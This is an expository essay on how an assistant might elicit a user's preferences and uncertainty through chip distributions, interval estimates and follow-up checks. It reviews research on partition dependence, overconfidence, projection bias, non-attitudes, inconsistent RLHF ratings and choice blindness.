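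The choice of ranges can affect even specialists' answers. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes a test in which members of the Decision Analysis Society gave probabilities for the society's size in five years. Half of them saw four ranges up to 1,000 members and one above. The others saw one range up to 1,000 and four above. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12 per cent in the first group and 27 per cent in the second.

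Business students did something similar with two stock indexes. They gave the probability that each would end the year at 4,000 or below, when either one or three of the four ranges they were shown covered those values. The bias can be measured like the anchoring index, by dividing the difference between the answers by the difference between the equal shares (25% and 75%).

| Question | Equal shares in the two layouts | Median answers | Index |
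|---|---|---|---|
| Society's membership (decision analysts) | 20% and 80% | 12% and 27% | 0.25 |
| NASDAQ (students who knew it fairly well) | 25% and 75% | 25% and 50% | 0.5 |
| Jakarta index (the same students, who knew almost nothing about it) | 25% and 75% | 25% and 75% | 1 |

On the Jakarta index, the median answers matched the equal shares exactly, so they reflected only how the researchers had drawn the ranges.

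The donor put 13 of the 20 chips above 20 per cent, which is a probability of 65 per cent. Suppose the donor really believes this and the index is 0.5. Three of the original five bins are above 20 per cent, so an equal split would put 60 per cent of the probability there. The donor's stated probability would be halfway between 65 and 60, or 62.5 per cent. If the assistant instead used four narrow bins from 0 to 20 and one wide bin for everything above, an equal split would put only 20 per cent of the probability in the wide bin. The stated probability would drop to 42.5 per cent and the median would fall below 20, so the assistant would send less money abroad even though the donor's view had not changed.

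This calculation treats an answer as a weighted average of the person's belief and an equal split. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* starts from a similar model and looks for ways to reduce the bias.

Extra bins do not seem to affect people's answers only by reminding them of possibilities they had overlooked. Fox and Clemen asked people which business school would next top a magazine's ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford within a single option, "a school other than Wharton", did not raise that option's probability, but giving each school its own option raised their total probability.

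Rakow, O'Hagan and Buck (2006), in *Trial Roulette*, found the same bias with chips, using over 700 distributions from 121 people. Having 20 chips or 33 made no systematic difference, nor did drawing wider ranges wider on the page. But when two or three bins covered a range instead of one, people put more of their chips there in 77 per cent of 52 comparisons, and fewer in 4 per cent. People who did the same task twice gave very similar answers (a median correlation of 0.94). This suggests they weren't answering carelessly, but it doesn't rule out bias, because the same bins would probably distort their answers the same way each time.

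Wording can have a similar effect without any visible bins. In a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, students gave a median probability of 30 per cent that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, but 15 per cent that the hottest day next week would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities (Sunday is the hottest day or it isn't), while the second suggests seven, one for each day. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated this research with 603 Americans. They judged the replication mostly successful, though the effects were weaker. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Letting people give a lower and an upper probability does not remove the bias, according to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*.

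In a question closer to values, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, also found that people divided money between beneficiaries differently depending on how the options were grouped. If an assistant lists health, housing and the arts at home and a single option for "abroad", an equal split sends 25 per cent abroad. If it lists "home", Africa, Asia and Latin America, an equal split sends 75 per cent abroad. The effect was weaker among people with stronger preferences. It may also be less general than it first seemed, since three later experiments in which 300 people chose sweets from separate bowls found no clear sign of it.

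Fox, Bardolet and Lieb argue that how attributes are divided also distorts the weights people give them. If so, splitting privacy into location, emails and contacts would increase its total weight, even if the user cared about it no more than before.

Variable intervals avoid bins, but more people find those questions difficult. A designer who prefers chips can give two random groups of users different bins and calculate the index. For an individual, the assistant can state one implication of the chips: "This suggests you'd probably want more than 20 per cent to go abroad. Is that right?" The donor can then correct the chips.

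### What a spread over one's own values means

The students' pill had a true success rate, so a spread of chips could show how unsure they were about it. The donor's chips are harder to interpret because there may be no single figure for the donor to be unsure about.

The donor may be unsure what figure they would settle on after more thought or information. If so, the chips show where they expect that figure to be, and the assistant can treat the distribution as a set of probabilities and use it to choose a cautious figure, such as the 16 per cent above. It may also be worth helping the donor find out more, for example about what charities abroad achieve with the money.

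Alternatively, the right figure may vary between situations. The donor might firmly want to send 15 per cent abroad in an ordinary year and 40 per cent after a major disaster. If disasters happened in about two years out of five, the average would be 25 per cent, but an assistant that sent that share every year would send 10 points too much in ordinary years and 15 too little in disaster years. More thought would not narrow this spread, and the assistant needs to know what the figure depends on.

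The donor may also be indifferent within a range. They might, for example, object only to figures below 15 or above 35 per cent. The assistant can then choose a figure within that range for some other reason, such as lower fees, and doesn't need to ask for a more exact one.

Specialists can confuse doubt with variation too. Bojke and colleagues warn that experts may report how much patients differ from one another instead of how unsure they are about the average. The doctor who gave up on chips in Grigore and colleagues' study also objected to having to combine several groups of patients in one distribution. Indifference, however, arises only in questions about values, because the answer to a factual question, such as how long a river is, isn't up to the person answering.

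The assistant could separate the three with a follow-up question:

> You put chips everywhere from 0 to 50 per cent. Which of these best explains why?
>
> - There is one right figure for me, but I haven't worked out what it is.
> - The right figure depends on what is happening.
> - I'd be equally happy with a range of figures.
> - Something else, or a mixture.

The assistant's next question depends on the donor's answer. If the donor is in doubt, the assistant can ask what would help them decide. If their figure changes, it can ask what the figure depends on. If they are indifferent, it can ask which figures would be too low or too high. If the donor reports a mixture, the assistant should deal with variation first, by asking them to place chips separately for ordinary years and disaster years. Any remaining spread within each kind of year is doubt or indifference.

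This question would need testing on real users before anyone relied on it. People who have no idea why they spread their chips may split fairly evenly between its options, because the options are themselves a partition. Some people may also choose "I haven't worked out what it is" because it sounds more conscientious than saying they don't mind.

The assistant could also ask for a forecast, such as "When you divide up your donations next December, what percentage will go abroad?" Bojke and colleagues recommend asking experts about quantities that someone could observe, and this one will appear in the donor's bank records. The chips would have a clear meaning, and the assistant could eventually check them. But the forecast is about what the donor will do, which may be less generous than what they think is right. It also combines doubt with variation, since the donor can't know whether there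 will be a disaster.

### When a simple choice is better

Many decisions depend on a single cut-off. Suppose the donor has to choose between a fund that sends 20 per cent abroad and one that sends 40, and errors in either direction are equally bad. The assistant then only needs to know whether the donor's figure is above or below 30. The donor could place 20 chips to show a 70 per cent chance that it is below, but asking "Which of these funds would you prefer?" is quicker and doesn't require the donor to think about probability. Similarly, for the calendar question, the assistant mainly needs to know whether privacy is worth 20 minutes of typing.

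A choice is also better for someone who has never thought about the matter in percentages. They can still place 20 chips, but, as with the Jakarta index, the result may mostly reflect the bins. In this example, both the chips and the answer involve percentages, so a donor could easily think each chip is 5 per cent of the money instead of 5 per cent of the probability.

These methods also take time. Grigore and colleagues' interviews averaged 28 minutes and covered two questions by two methods, with a researcher there to explain. Software could be faster, but few people would answer several stages of questions to set up a small monthly donation.

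Asking for a distribution is most useful when the assistant has to choose a figure itself, the donor is in real doubt, and errors are serious or worse in one direction. Someone setting up a charitable trust with rules that are hard to change might reasonably spend half an hour placing chips, while someone who gives £50 a year should probably just choose between two or three funds.

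## Reading stated ranges that are too narrow

Suppose the donor skips the chips and says there is a 90 per cent chance that the right share to send abroad is between 20 and 40 per cent. An assistant that takes this literally will treat any share below 20 per cent as very unlikely. On questions of fact that would usually be a mistake, because people's ranges miss the truth far more often than they expect.

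A person is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often they are right. For example, about 90 in every 100 of their 90 per cent ranges should contain the true value. A single range cannot show whether someone is calibrated, since it either contains the value or doesn't. Overprecision is a form of overconfidence in which someone's ranges are too narrow to contain the true value as often as they claim. Ranges can also be too wide. Someone who always answers "between 0 and 100 per cent" is never wrong but gives no useful information.

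McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, report that people's 90 per cent ranges typically contain the truth about half the time. People who know the subject well do no better. The researchers asked IT professionals and students in San Diego about the IT industry and about the students' university, so that each group was expert on one topic. Experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained the truth about as often as non-experts' ranges. A donor who has thought hard about charity could also state ranges that are too narrow.

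### Why people state narrow ranges

One explanation is that people rely on too few memories. Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) proposed that people recall a small sample of relevant cases and assume that its spread is the spread of all cases. Some arithmetic shows how badly this can go. If someone draws n cases at random and gives the lowest and highest as a range, the range will on average contain this share of all cases:

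(n − 1) / (n + 1)

A donor who remembers four earlier decisions and answers with the lowest and highest is therefore giving a 60 per cent range. They would have to remember 19 to give a 90 per cent range. The decisions people remember also aren't a random sample. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) argued that people look harder for evidence that supports their answer than for evidence against it, and found that asking people for contrary evidence lowered their confidence.

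People may also prefer an informative answer to a safe one. If a friend asks how long a drive takes, "between 3 hours and 5 days" is almost certainly right, but nobody would say it. *The Case for Overconfidence Is Overstated*, an essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, argues that narrow ranges need not show irrational overconfidence, because people may state a narrower range than the one they would defend as 90 per cent likely. A donor talking to an assistant might well think a narrow answer is the helpful one. The assistant could explain that a wide range is useful because it will make it more careful, though it is unclear how much that would change the donor's answer.

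Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, found direct evidence for a third cause: people know they are ignorant but don't widen their ranges to reflect it. Their questions combined two kinds of uncertainty. For example, commuting times in Austin vary from person to person, and most people are also unsure of the typical time. A good answer about a randomly chosen commuter has to allow for both.

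In the clearest of their three experiments, 960 people answered questions about quantities such as commuting time and income, each divided into five categories. Half picked the category they thought was most common and estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person would be in it. The other half estimated the share of people in the most common category, whichever it was. Their average answer was 42 per cent, very close to the true figure of 41, so they had a good idea of how concentrated people were in one category. Those who had to pick a category gave almost the same answer, 41 per cent, as if they were bound to have picked the most common one, but the categories they picked held only 28 per cent of people.

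Some participants also rated how sure they were about which category was most common. Among the least confident, those who had picked a category gave estimates 14 percentage points lower than those who hadn't, which is the right direction. Among the most confident, their estimates were 15 points higher, which cannot be right because no category holds more people than the most common one. Soll and colleagues concluded that people roughly average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should add them.

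The donor's figure can combine variation between years with doubt in the same way. If the variation has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the doubt has a standard deviation of 9, and the two are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(12² + 9²) = 15. Averaging the two gives 10.5 instead, which makes the range 30% too narrow.

When Soll and colleagues gave people a hint by telling them the median for each question, people centred their distributions better but did not narrow them. In another experiment, the researchers gave people a hint for three questions and then withdrew it, and people did not widen their distributions. Telling a donor to "remember how unsure you are" is therefore unlikely to widen their range enough.

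### Asking for each end separately

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, compared two ways of asking people for a range with an 80 per cent chance of containing the truth. Some people gave the whole range at once. Others answered two separate questions, giving one number they were 90 per cent sure was below the truth and another they were 90 per cent sure was above it. The two methods should give the same range, but the ranges given at once contained the truth 39 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for those built from two answers.

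The improvement fits the memory explanation, because each question prompts a new search. Mandelkern and a co-author read the same gap as a sign that a range stated in one go is not what the person really believes. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, splitting the question takes the user a few seconds, and 57 per cent is still well below 80.

A four-step question lets people choose their own level of confidence. Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested it on specialists in public health and ecology. For the donor, it would go like this:

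1. Realistically, what is the lowest the right share could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the right share is between your lowest and highest figures?

The assistant then stretches or shrinks the answers to a standard level. If the donor says 20, 40, 30 and "60 per cent", the usual formula for an 80 per cent range multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60:

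lower end = 30 − (30 − 20) × 80/60 = 16.7

upper end = 30 + (40 − 30) × 80/60 = 43.3

Across three studies with 79 experts in total, Speirs‐Bridge and colleagues found that 80 per cent ranges contained the truth 68 per cent of the time, which is much better than the usual result. The advantage over a three-step version, which fixes the confidence level in advance, was moderate (a Cohen's d of 0.61), but with so few experts the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to very large. The formula also doesn't widen ranges quite enough. If the donor's uncertainty follows a bell curve, going from 60 to 80 per cent should give a range of about 15 to 45.

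The four-step question puts the range before the best guess, partly to stop people from anchoring on the guess. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this order matters. In three experiments, 550 people estimated percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Giving the best guess first did not make the ranges narrower, change people's confidence in them or affect how often they contained the truth. In both orders the 80 per cent ranges were too narrow, containing the truth 62 to 67 per cent of the time. Best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came last, but only one of nine separate tests was significant.

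Mandel and colleagues also had to discard about a quarter of the answer sets in their first two experiments because the sets were incomplete or impossible. Some people, for example, gave a best guess outside their own range. Adding reminders and moving the task to the start of the survey cut the share to 11 per cent. An assistant can catch such answers immediately and ask again.

The assistant could instead propose the range. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that people were overconfident when they produced ranges themselves, but that this overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged how likely those same ranges were to contain the answer. The assistant could ask "How likely is it that your figure is between 20 and 40?" and widen the range until the donor says 90 per cent. But the assistant's numbers can act as anchors, and this risk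 matters more when there is no true figure for the donor to correct towards.

### Whether a full distribution makes people less sure

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked people to give a probability for every bin in a set covering all possible answers, much like placing chips in the bins. They reasoned that this would force people to consider values they would otherwise ignore. From each distribution they calculated the range that held 90 per cent of the probability, and compared it with ranges people had stated directly.

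| What people estimated | Stated 90% ranges containing the truth | Calculated 90% ranges containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month later | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington a month later | 29% | 74% |
| Year each 20th-century US president was first elected | 54% | 77% |

The calculated ranges were clearly better in all three experiments. For the presidents, they were twice as wide as the stated ranges (36 years versus 18). Their midpoints were no closer to the truth, so giving distributions had not improved people's knowledge. Haran and colleagues thought doing this had changed how people think, because people who had already given distributions for eight presidents stated wider ranges for the next eight (21 years versus 16).

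Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, pointed out a flaw in the comparison. People stated one set of ranges themselves, while the other set was calculated, and the calculation can produce a wide range even for someone who feels quite sure. Suppose the donor thinks that only figures between 20 and 40 are possible, but puts one chip in each of three other bins out of politeness. Those three chips hold 15 per cent of the probability, so a 90 per cent range has to extend beyond 20 to 40, even though the donor is no less sure.

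Hu and Simmons removed this confound by measuring everyone's confidence with the same questions. Participants made a best guess, and a random group of them also gave a distribution. Everyone then rated their confidence in the guess and said how likely it was to be close to the right answer, with "close" usually meaning within five points. If giving a distribution makes people less sure, that group should have given lower answers to both questions.

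In ten preregistered studies, some on sports results and some on other people's preferences, giving a distribution usually made people more confident and never made them significantly less so. One study asked 1,816 participants to guess what percentage of participants prefer Thanksgiving to Christmas. Giving a distribution, whether before or after the guess, raised their stated chance of being close by 4 to 5 percentage points, but their guesses were no more accurate. People were already too confident. In a study of American football scores, they put the chance of being within five points at 61 per cent on average and were right 38 per cent of the time.

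The increases were small, and two of the ten studies found no effect. Still, most results went in the same direction, the opposite of what Hu and Simmons had expected. They also failed to reproduce the lasting effect on later ranges.

Their explanation is that people put most of the probability near their own guess, look at the result and feel reassured. Two later studies of basketball scores support this. Confidence rose when people assigned probabilities to the bins, but not when they only ticked the bins that might contain the answer. The studies also gave good evidence for the polite chips, since more than 60 per cent of the people who did both tasks gave some probability to bins they had just left unticked.

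Hu and Simmons replicated the finding that calculated ranges are usually wider than stated ones. An assistant that only wants a range likely to contain the answer may therefore still do better with a distribution, whatever the donor's reason for spreading the chips. But polite chips depend on how many bins are on the screen and very little on how unsure the donor is, so they make it harder to tell a doubtful donor from a decided one. In the football study, the width of people's ranges was almost unrelated to whether they would bet on their guess (a correlation of −0.05 for stated ranges and −0.11 for calculated ones). How confident they said they were was a better predictor, though still a weak one (0.28). The assistant should therefore ask about confidence as well as chips, and ask about confidence first because placing the chips can raise it.

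### What a range about one's own values could get wrong

In all of these experiments, the researchers could check the answers against a fact. Even the questions about preferences concerned other people's preferences, which the researchers could count. Nobody can call the donor's range too narrow without first saying what it should have contained.

One candidate is the answer the donor gives next month. The range then means there is a 90 per cent chance that the later answer falls between 20 and 40, which the assistant can check by asking again. An answer within the range shows only that the donor is consistent, and some donors will be consistent because they remember what they said.

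Another is the choice the donor makes when real money is at stake. Here there is evidence that people's forecasts tend to err towards their present tastes, which economists call projection bias. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later, at a time of day when they would probably be hungry. Of those who chose while hungry, 78 per cent picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56 per cent of those who chose just after lunch. The bias affects purchases too. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) found that people who ordered winter clothing from a catalogue on a day 30°F colder were about 4 per cent more likely to return it.

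Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) modelled the bias as a weighted average:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

At α = 0 people predict perfectly, and at α = 1 they assume that nothing will change. Applying the same average to the donor's percentages gives a rough illustration. Suppose the donor wants to send 15 per cent abroad in an ordinary year and 40 per cent after a disaster, and α is 0.4. If asked about next year while a famine is in the news, the donor will predict 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 40 = 25 per cent for an ordinary year, so a range of 20 to 30 misses the 15. If asked in a quiet month about a disaster year, the donor will predict 30 per cent, which is 10 points too low. Widening the range would catch some of these misses, but asking at a different time or about each situation separately deals with the cause.

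The remaining candidate is how satisfied the donor feels afterwards. People often expect events to affect their feelings more, and for longer, than they do. In a study by Gilbert and colleagues (1998), junior academics expected that failing to get tenure would leave them much less happy for years. Yet other academics who had been turned down were about as happy as those who had succeeded, though comparing different people is only indirect evidence. Levine and colleagues (2012) argued that such studies exaggerate the error by asking people to predict their feelings about an event and later asking how they feel in general. In their own studies, forecasts were much more accurate when both questions were about the event. Other researchers disputed this, and the size of the error is still uncertain.

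This evidence can't show that the later choice or feeling is what the person really values. The office workers chose unhealthy snacks far more often on the spot than they had a week ahead, and many people would say the earlier choice was better. A donor might fix a percentage in January to keep the news from influencing it. An academic can care about tenure for reasons other than happiness. An assistant that widened or shifted a donor's range until it matched their choices in the moment would become good at predicting the donor's impulses, which may differ from their values.

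The studies also measured single forecasts and choices. They show that forecasts can be off in a predictable direction, but not how wide a 90 per cent range about one's own future answers needs to be. The 50 per cent figure comes from questions of fact and may not apply to these ranges.

### Correcting the range

If the assistant has chosen something to check against, it can correct for overprecision with simple arithmetic. Suppose it checks against later answers and finds that 90 per cent ranges from donors like this one contain the later answer only half the time. This donor's stated range was 20 to 40, so the midpoint is 30 and each end is 10 away. Assume that later answers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the midpoint.

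1. In a normal distribution, 90 per cent of values are within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. Taken literally, the range implies a standard deviation of 10 / 1.645 = 6.1.
2. Half of the values are within 0.674 standard deviations. Since the range really captures half, the standard deviation is 10 / 0.674 = 14.8.
3. The corrected 90 per cent range is 30 ± 1.645 × 14.8, or about 6 to 54.

The stated range was therefore about 41 per cent as wide as it should have been. This is close to the worst cases Soll and Klayman found on questions of fact, where ranges were only 40 per cent as wide as they needed to be.

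The correction can change what the assistant does. For the donor who minds sending too much abroad more than sending too little, the assistant sends the share at the lower quartile. That share is about 26 per cent if the stated range is taken literally, but 20 per cent after the correction.

The corrected range depends heavily on the bell curve, because the assistant has observed how often answers fall between 20 and 40 but is guessing how far away the others are. If all figures within some limit were equally likely, the corrected range would be 12 to 48. With a distribution that allows more extreme values (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), it would be about −1 to 61, which is impossible because the share sent abroad can't be negative. Near 0 or 100 per cent, even the bell curve gives impossible figures, so the assistant should do the calculation on a scale without limits, such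 as the logarithm of the odds. The estimate of the lower quartile is safer because it stays at 20 for any symmetrical distribution, with half the answers inside the range and a quarter on each side.

The assistant should check that symmetry too. If most of the misses are above 40, perhaps because it always asks in quiet months, it should shift the range up before widening it.

The assistant also needs calibration questions to estimate the 50 per cent figure. Ideally these are of the same kind, such as how the donor would divide money between health and education or between local and national charities. The donor gives a 90 per cent range for each, and the assistant asks again later without showing the earlier answers. Trivia questions would be quicker, but a person's ranges for the lengths of rivers may be a poor guide to their ranges for their own opinions. Nor can the assistant apply the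 same correction to everyone. Some of the students' distributions in the pill experiment were already far too wide, and widening them would have made them worse.

One person cannot answer enough questions for a precise correction. If 10 of a donor's 20 ranges contain the later answer, the true rate could plausibly be from about 28 to 72 per cent. The corrected range would be 15 to 45 at 72 per cent, but 0 to 76 at 28 per cent. Pooling 400 answers from different users narrows the plausible rate to between 45 and 55 per cent, and the standard deviation to between 13 and 17. Because the pooled figure is an average, it will widen ranges too much for some people and too little for others. A reasonable compromise is to start from the pooled figure and move towards the individual's record as it grows.

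The assistant should also keep the wording of the question the same once it has measured the hit rate. If it adds a warning that most people's ranges are too narrow, a donor may widen theirs from 20–40 to 10–50 before answering. Applying the old correction to that wider range would give about −19 to 79, and the assistant would treat a donor with a fairly clear view as someone who had none.

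## Checking whether an answer reflects a settled view

When a donor says that between 20 and 40 per cent of the money should go abroad, widening the range helps only if the donor already had a view. Some people name a range just because the assistant asked for one.

Simpler questions have the same problem. Suppose the calendar user answers "keep it private". The answer may reflect a settled preference, which the user already held and would express just as clearly if the question were worded differently. It may reflect a constructed preference, which the user formed on the spot but which can still be sincere and sensible. It may be a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no view and wants to get past the screen. Or the user may have misread the question, perhaps thinking "private" means that colleagues can't see their appointments.

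When a user taps an answer, they may be reporting a settled preference, forming one on the spot, picking an option without having a view, or misreading the question. The assistant records the same tap in all four cases, but it should respond differently to each. It can rely on a settled preference. A preference formed on the spot still shows something about what the user cares about, but the assistant should ask more carefully before doing anything drastic. An answer with no view behind it contains no information about the user's values, and if the user misread the question, the assistant should ask a clearer one.

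### People who answer without a view

The best-known evidence for non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse (1964). Interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Judging by voting records, Converse thought that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side.

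Answers four years apart matched each other about as well as answers two years apart. If people's opinions had been drifting, the answers should have matched less well over the longer gap. Converse could find only one plausible model that produced this pattern, in which some people have a fixed view and everyone else answers at random. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity, on which fewer than 20 per cent of the public seemed to have a real opinion. It fitted the other questions less well, probably because a few people had really changed sides.

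The model also shows that giving the same answer twice can be weak evidence of a settled view. If 30 people in 100 have a fixed view and the other 70 toss a coin, 65 will give the same answer twice, which matches Converse's 13 in 20. Of those 65, 35 are guessing. Even among people who give the same answer three times, more than a third are guessing.

Christopher Achen (1975) objected that answers could look just as erratic if nearly everyone had a stable opinion but vague questions recorded it badly. Converse's partial reply was that people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the same questions, so the wording was clear enough for them. It may still have been too vague for people who knew less.

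### Views formed while answering

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, makes a different case against settled views. He thinks many preferences don't exist until people are asked for them, and he illustrates this with the third umpire in an old baseball joke. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them.

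An object that is heavier than another on a pan balance will also be heavier on a sliding scale. If preferences worked like weights, people would rank options the same way whether they chose between them or priced them, but preference reversals show that they often don't. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) tested whether circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) caused these reversals, and found that they explained only 10 per cent. The other 90 per cent arose because people valued the same bet differently when pricing it than when choosing. Irwin and colleagues (1993) came closer to questions of value by asking about cleaner air and a better computer. They found that 41 per cent of people chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer.

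These people may still have had a settled preference and been bad at pricing it. Reversals did disappear in some market experiments that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but people may have either discovered what they wanted or learned to avoid the penalties. Slovic points out that calling a bet "overpriced" does not make the choice the true preference. The claim that people construct their preferences also applies only to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. A user who has been stalked probably doesn't need to construct a view about location data.

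### Inconsistent ratings in AI training data

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the human ratings RLHF relies on may not reflect preferences at all. They searched two existing datasets for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were.

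To find similar pairs, the researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match. The cut-off for a similar pair was 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. The researchers counted a similar pair as inconsistent if one person's scores for it were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent).

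They then examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given different scores to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. One person had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello", which was "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, because they could see no basis for a preference, and 14 as constructed preferences. For example, someone gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like carelessness or confusion about the task. In one of them, someone gave a score of 47 to a chatbot that had merely repeated the prompt. In the last case, the person seemed to have a real view but not to have settled it yet.

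The study is good evidence that raters contradict themselves, but a poor guide to how often they do. In PRISM, people rated replies, while the similarity score compared prompts. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same reply, so in the other 71 the person may have liked one reply better. The rate also depends on which pairs the researchers include. In a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs, with the same cut-off of 0.9, 55 per cent were inconsistent.

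The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the two requests differ in ways that should affect the score. In one pair, for example, one request asks for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat than the other. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues count a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction as the right response to such pairs, but the 35.7 per cent appears to include these responses, about 106 in all, as inconsistencies.

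The three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent are a better test. On these, 29 per cent of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17 per cent by more than 30. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems. But it is debatable whether even these pairs are equivalent. In the pair about finding flaws in an app, one request specified "without exploiting them" and the other asked for "detailed steps", which a rater could reasonably find more worrying.

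The 44 hand-classified cases have a different weakness. The researchers considered the type of content when classifying them, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. Only four cases involved contested values, and none of those was classified as a non-attitude. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often people invent answers to questions like the one about privacy.

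The researchers also measured inconsistency another way. They sorted the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of requests. They then simulated panels of five raters, who decided by majority whether each request was harmful. They report that drawing the panels only from the more consistent half of the raters flipped the verdict for 18.6 per cent of requests.

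This measure never compares two answers to the same question. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones on the same theme will also give varied ratings. The appendix lists 17 flips when panels came from the more consistent half and 11 when they came from the less consistent half, so some flips seem likely whichever half is dropped. Dropping a random half would show how many flips to expect regardless of consistency.

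The more consistent half also rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering for consistency favours strict raters. Nobody knows whether their verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve the trained model.

### Asking people to confirm or explain an answer

Research on choice blindness suggests that reading an answer back to the user and asking them to confirm or explain it is a weak check. In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

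In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when their choice is swapped in the kind of comparison task used in RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of these comparisons, the next page showed the response they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", with a request to justify their choice. Participants missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

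One participant had picked a response that explained why Lucifer is known as the morning star by describing how people came to associate Venus with the devil. The next page showed a response that confused Lucifer with a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

If the calendar assistant has misrecorded an answer and asks, "You'd like to share your location, is that right?", the user may therefore say yes and even give a plausible reason. The mistake could also change what the user wants. Wu cites an earlier study in which secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote.

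The 91 per cent may include swaps that participants noticed but didn't mention, because a swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that the response was not the one they had chosen. Afterwards, 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Language models coded the written justifications, which fell into four groups.

| What the justification contained | Share of 200 swaps |
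|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong response | 9% |
| Reasons that fitted the response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the swapped response | 21% |
| Praise too vague to fit either ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly reflected the swapped text, and over a third still matched the original choice. Many participants apparently kept their original reason for choosing, even though they didn't object to the swap. Wu also didn't ask participants to compare the same pair again, so the experiment can't show whether their original choices were stable. It does show that people are poor at noticing when someone misreports their choice, at least when they chose between two unfamiliar texts and nothing depended on the choice. In an earlier study of moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half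 of the swaps. A user who cares about privacy might be even more likely to notice a misreported choice about it.

Showing both options and asking the user to choose again is the safer approach for an assistant. Asking for reasons is still worthwhile when the assistant suspects that the user misread the question. If the user says, "I don't want my boss to see my dentist appointments", the assistant learns that the user was answering a different question.

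### What each check can find

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing whether an answer stays the same after changes that shouldn't affect it. Each change exposes a different problem. A designer also needs a way to catch misreadings.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question later | Guessing | People who remember their first answer, or who guess or misread the same way twice |
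| Ask in different words | Answers that depend on the wording | Anything that both wordings leave out |
| Change the order of the options | Picking whatever comes first | People who tap "allow" on everything |
| Offer "I have no view on this" | People willing to admit that they have none | People who would rather seem decided |
| Ask what the chosen setting will do | Misreading | People who understand the setting but don't care about it |

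The "no view" option can also excuse too many people from answering. Krosnick and colleagues (2002) found that it attracted people who were putting in little effort, and that adding it did not make the remaining answers more reliable. If the decision is important, an assistant should therefore treat "no view" as a reason to ask a better question.

A changed answer is also ambiguous, because the user may have been guessing or may have changed their mind. Kiley (2021) distinguishes between people who briefly depart from a settled position and people whose changes last. Two answers aren't enough to tell these cases apart. If the user says "private", then "share", then "private" again, the middle answer was probably a lapse, or all three were guesses. If they instead keep saying "share" after switching, the assistant should follow the newer view.

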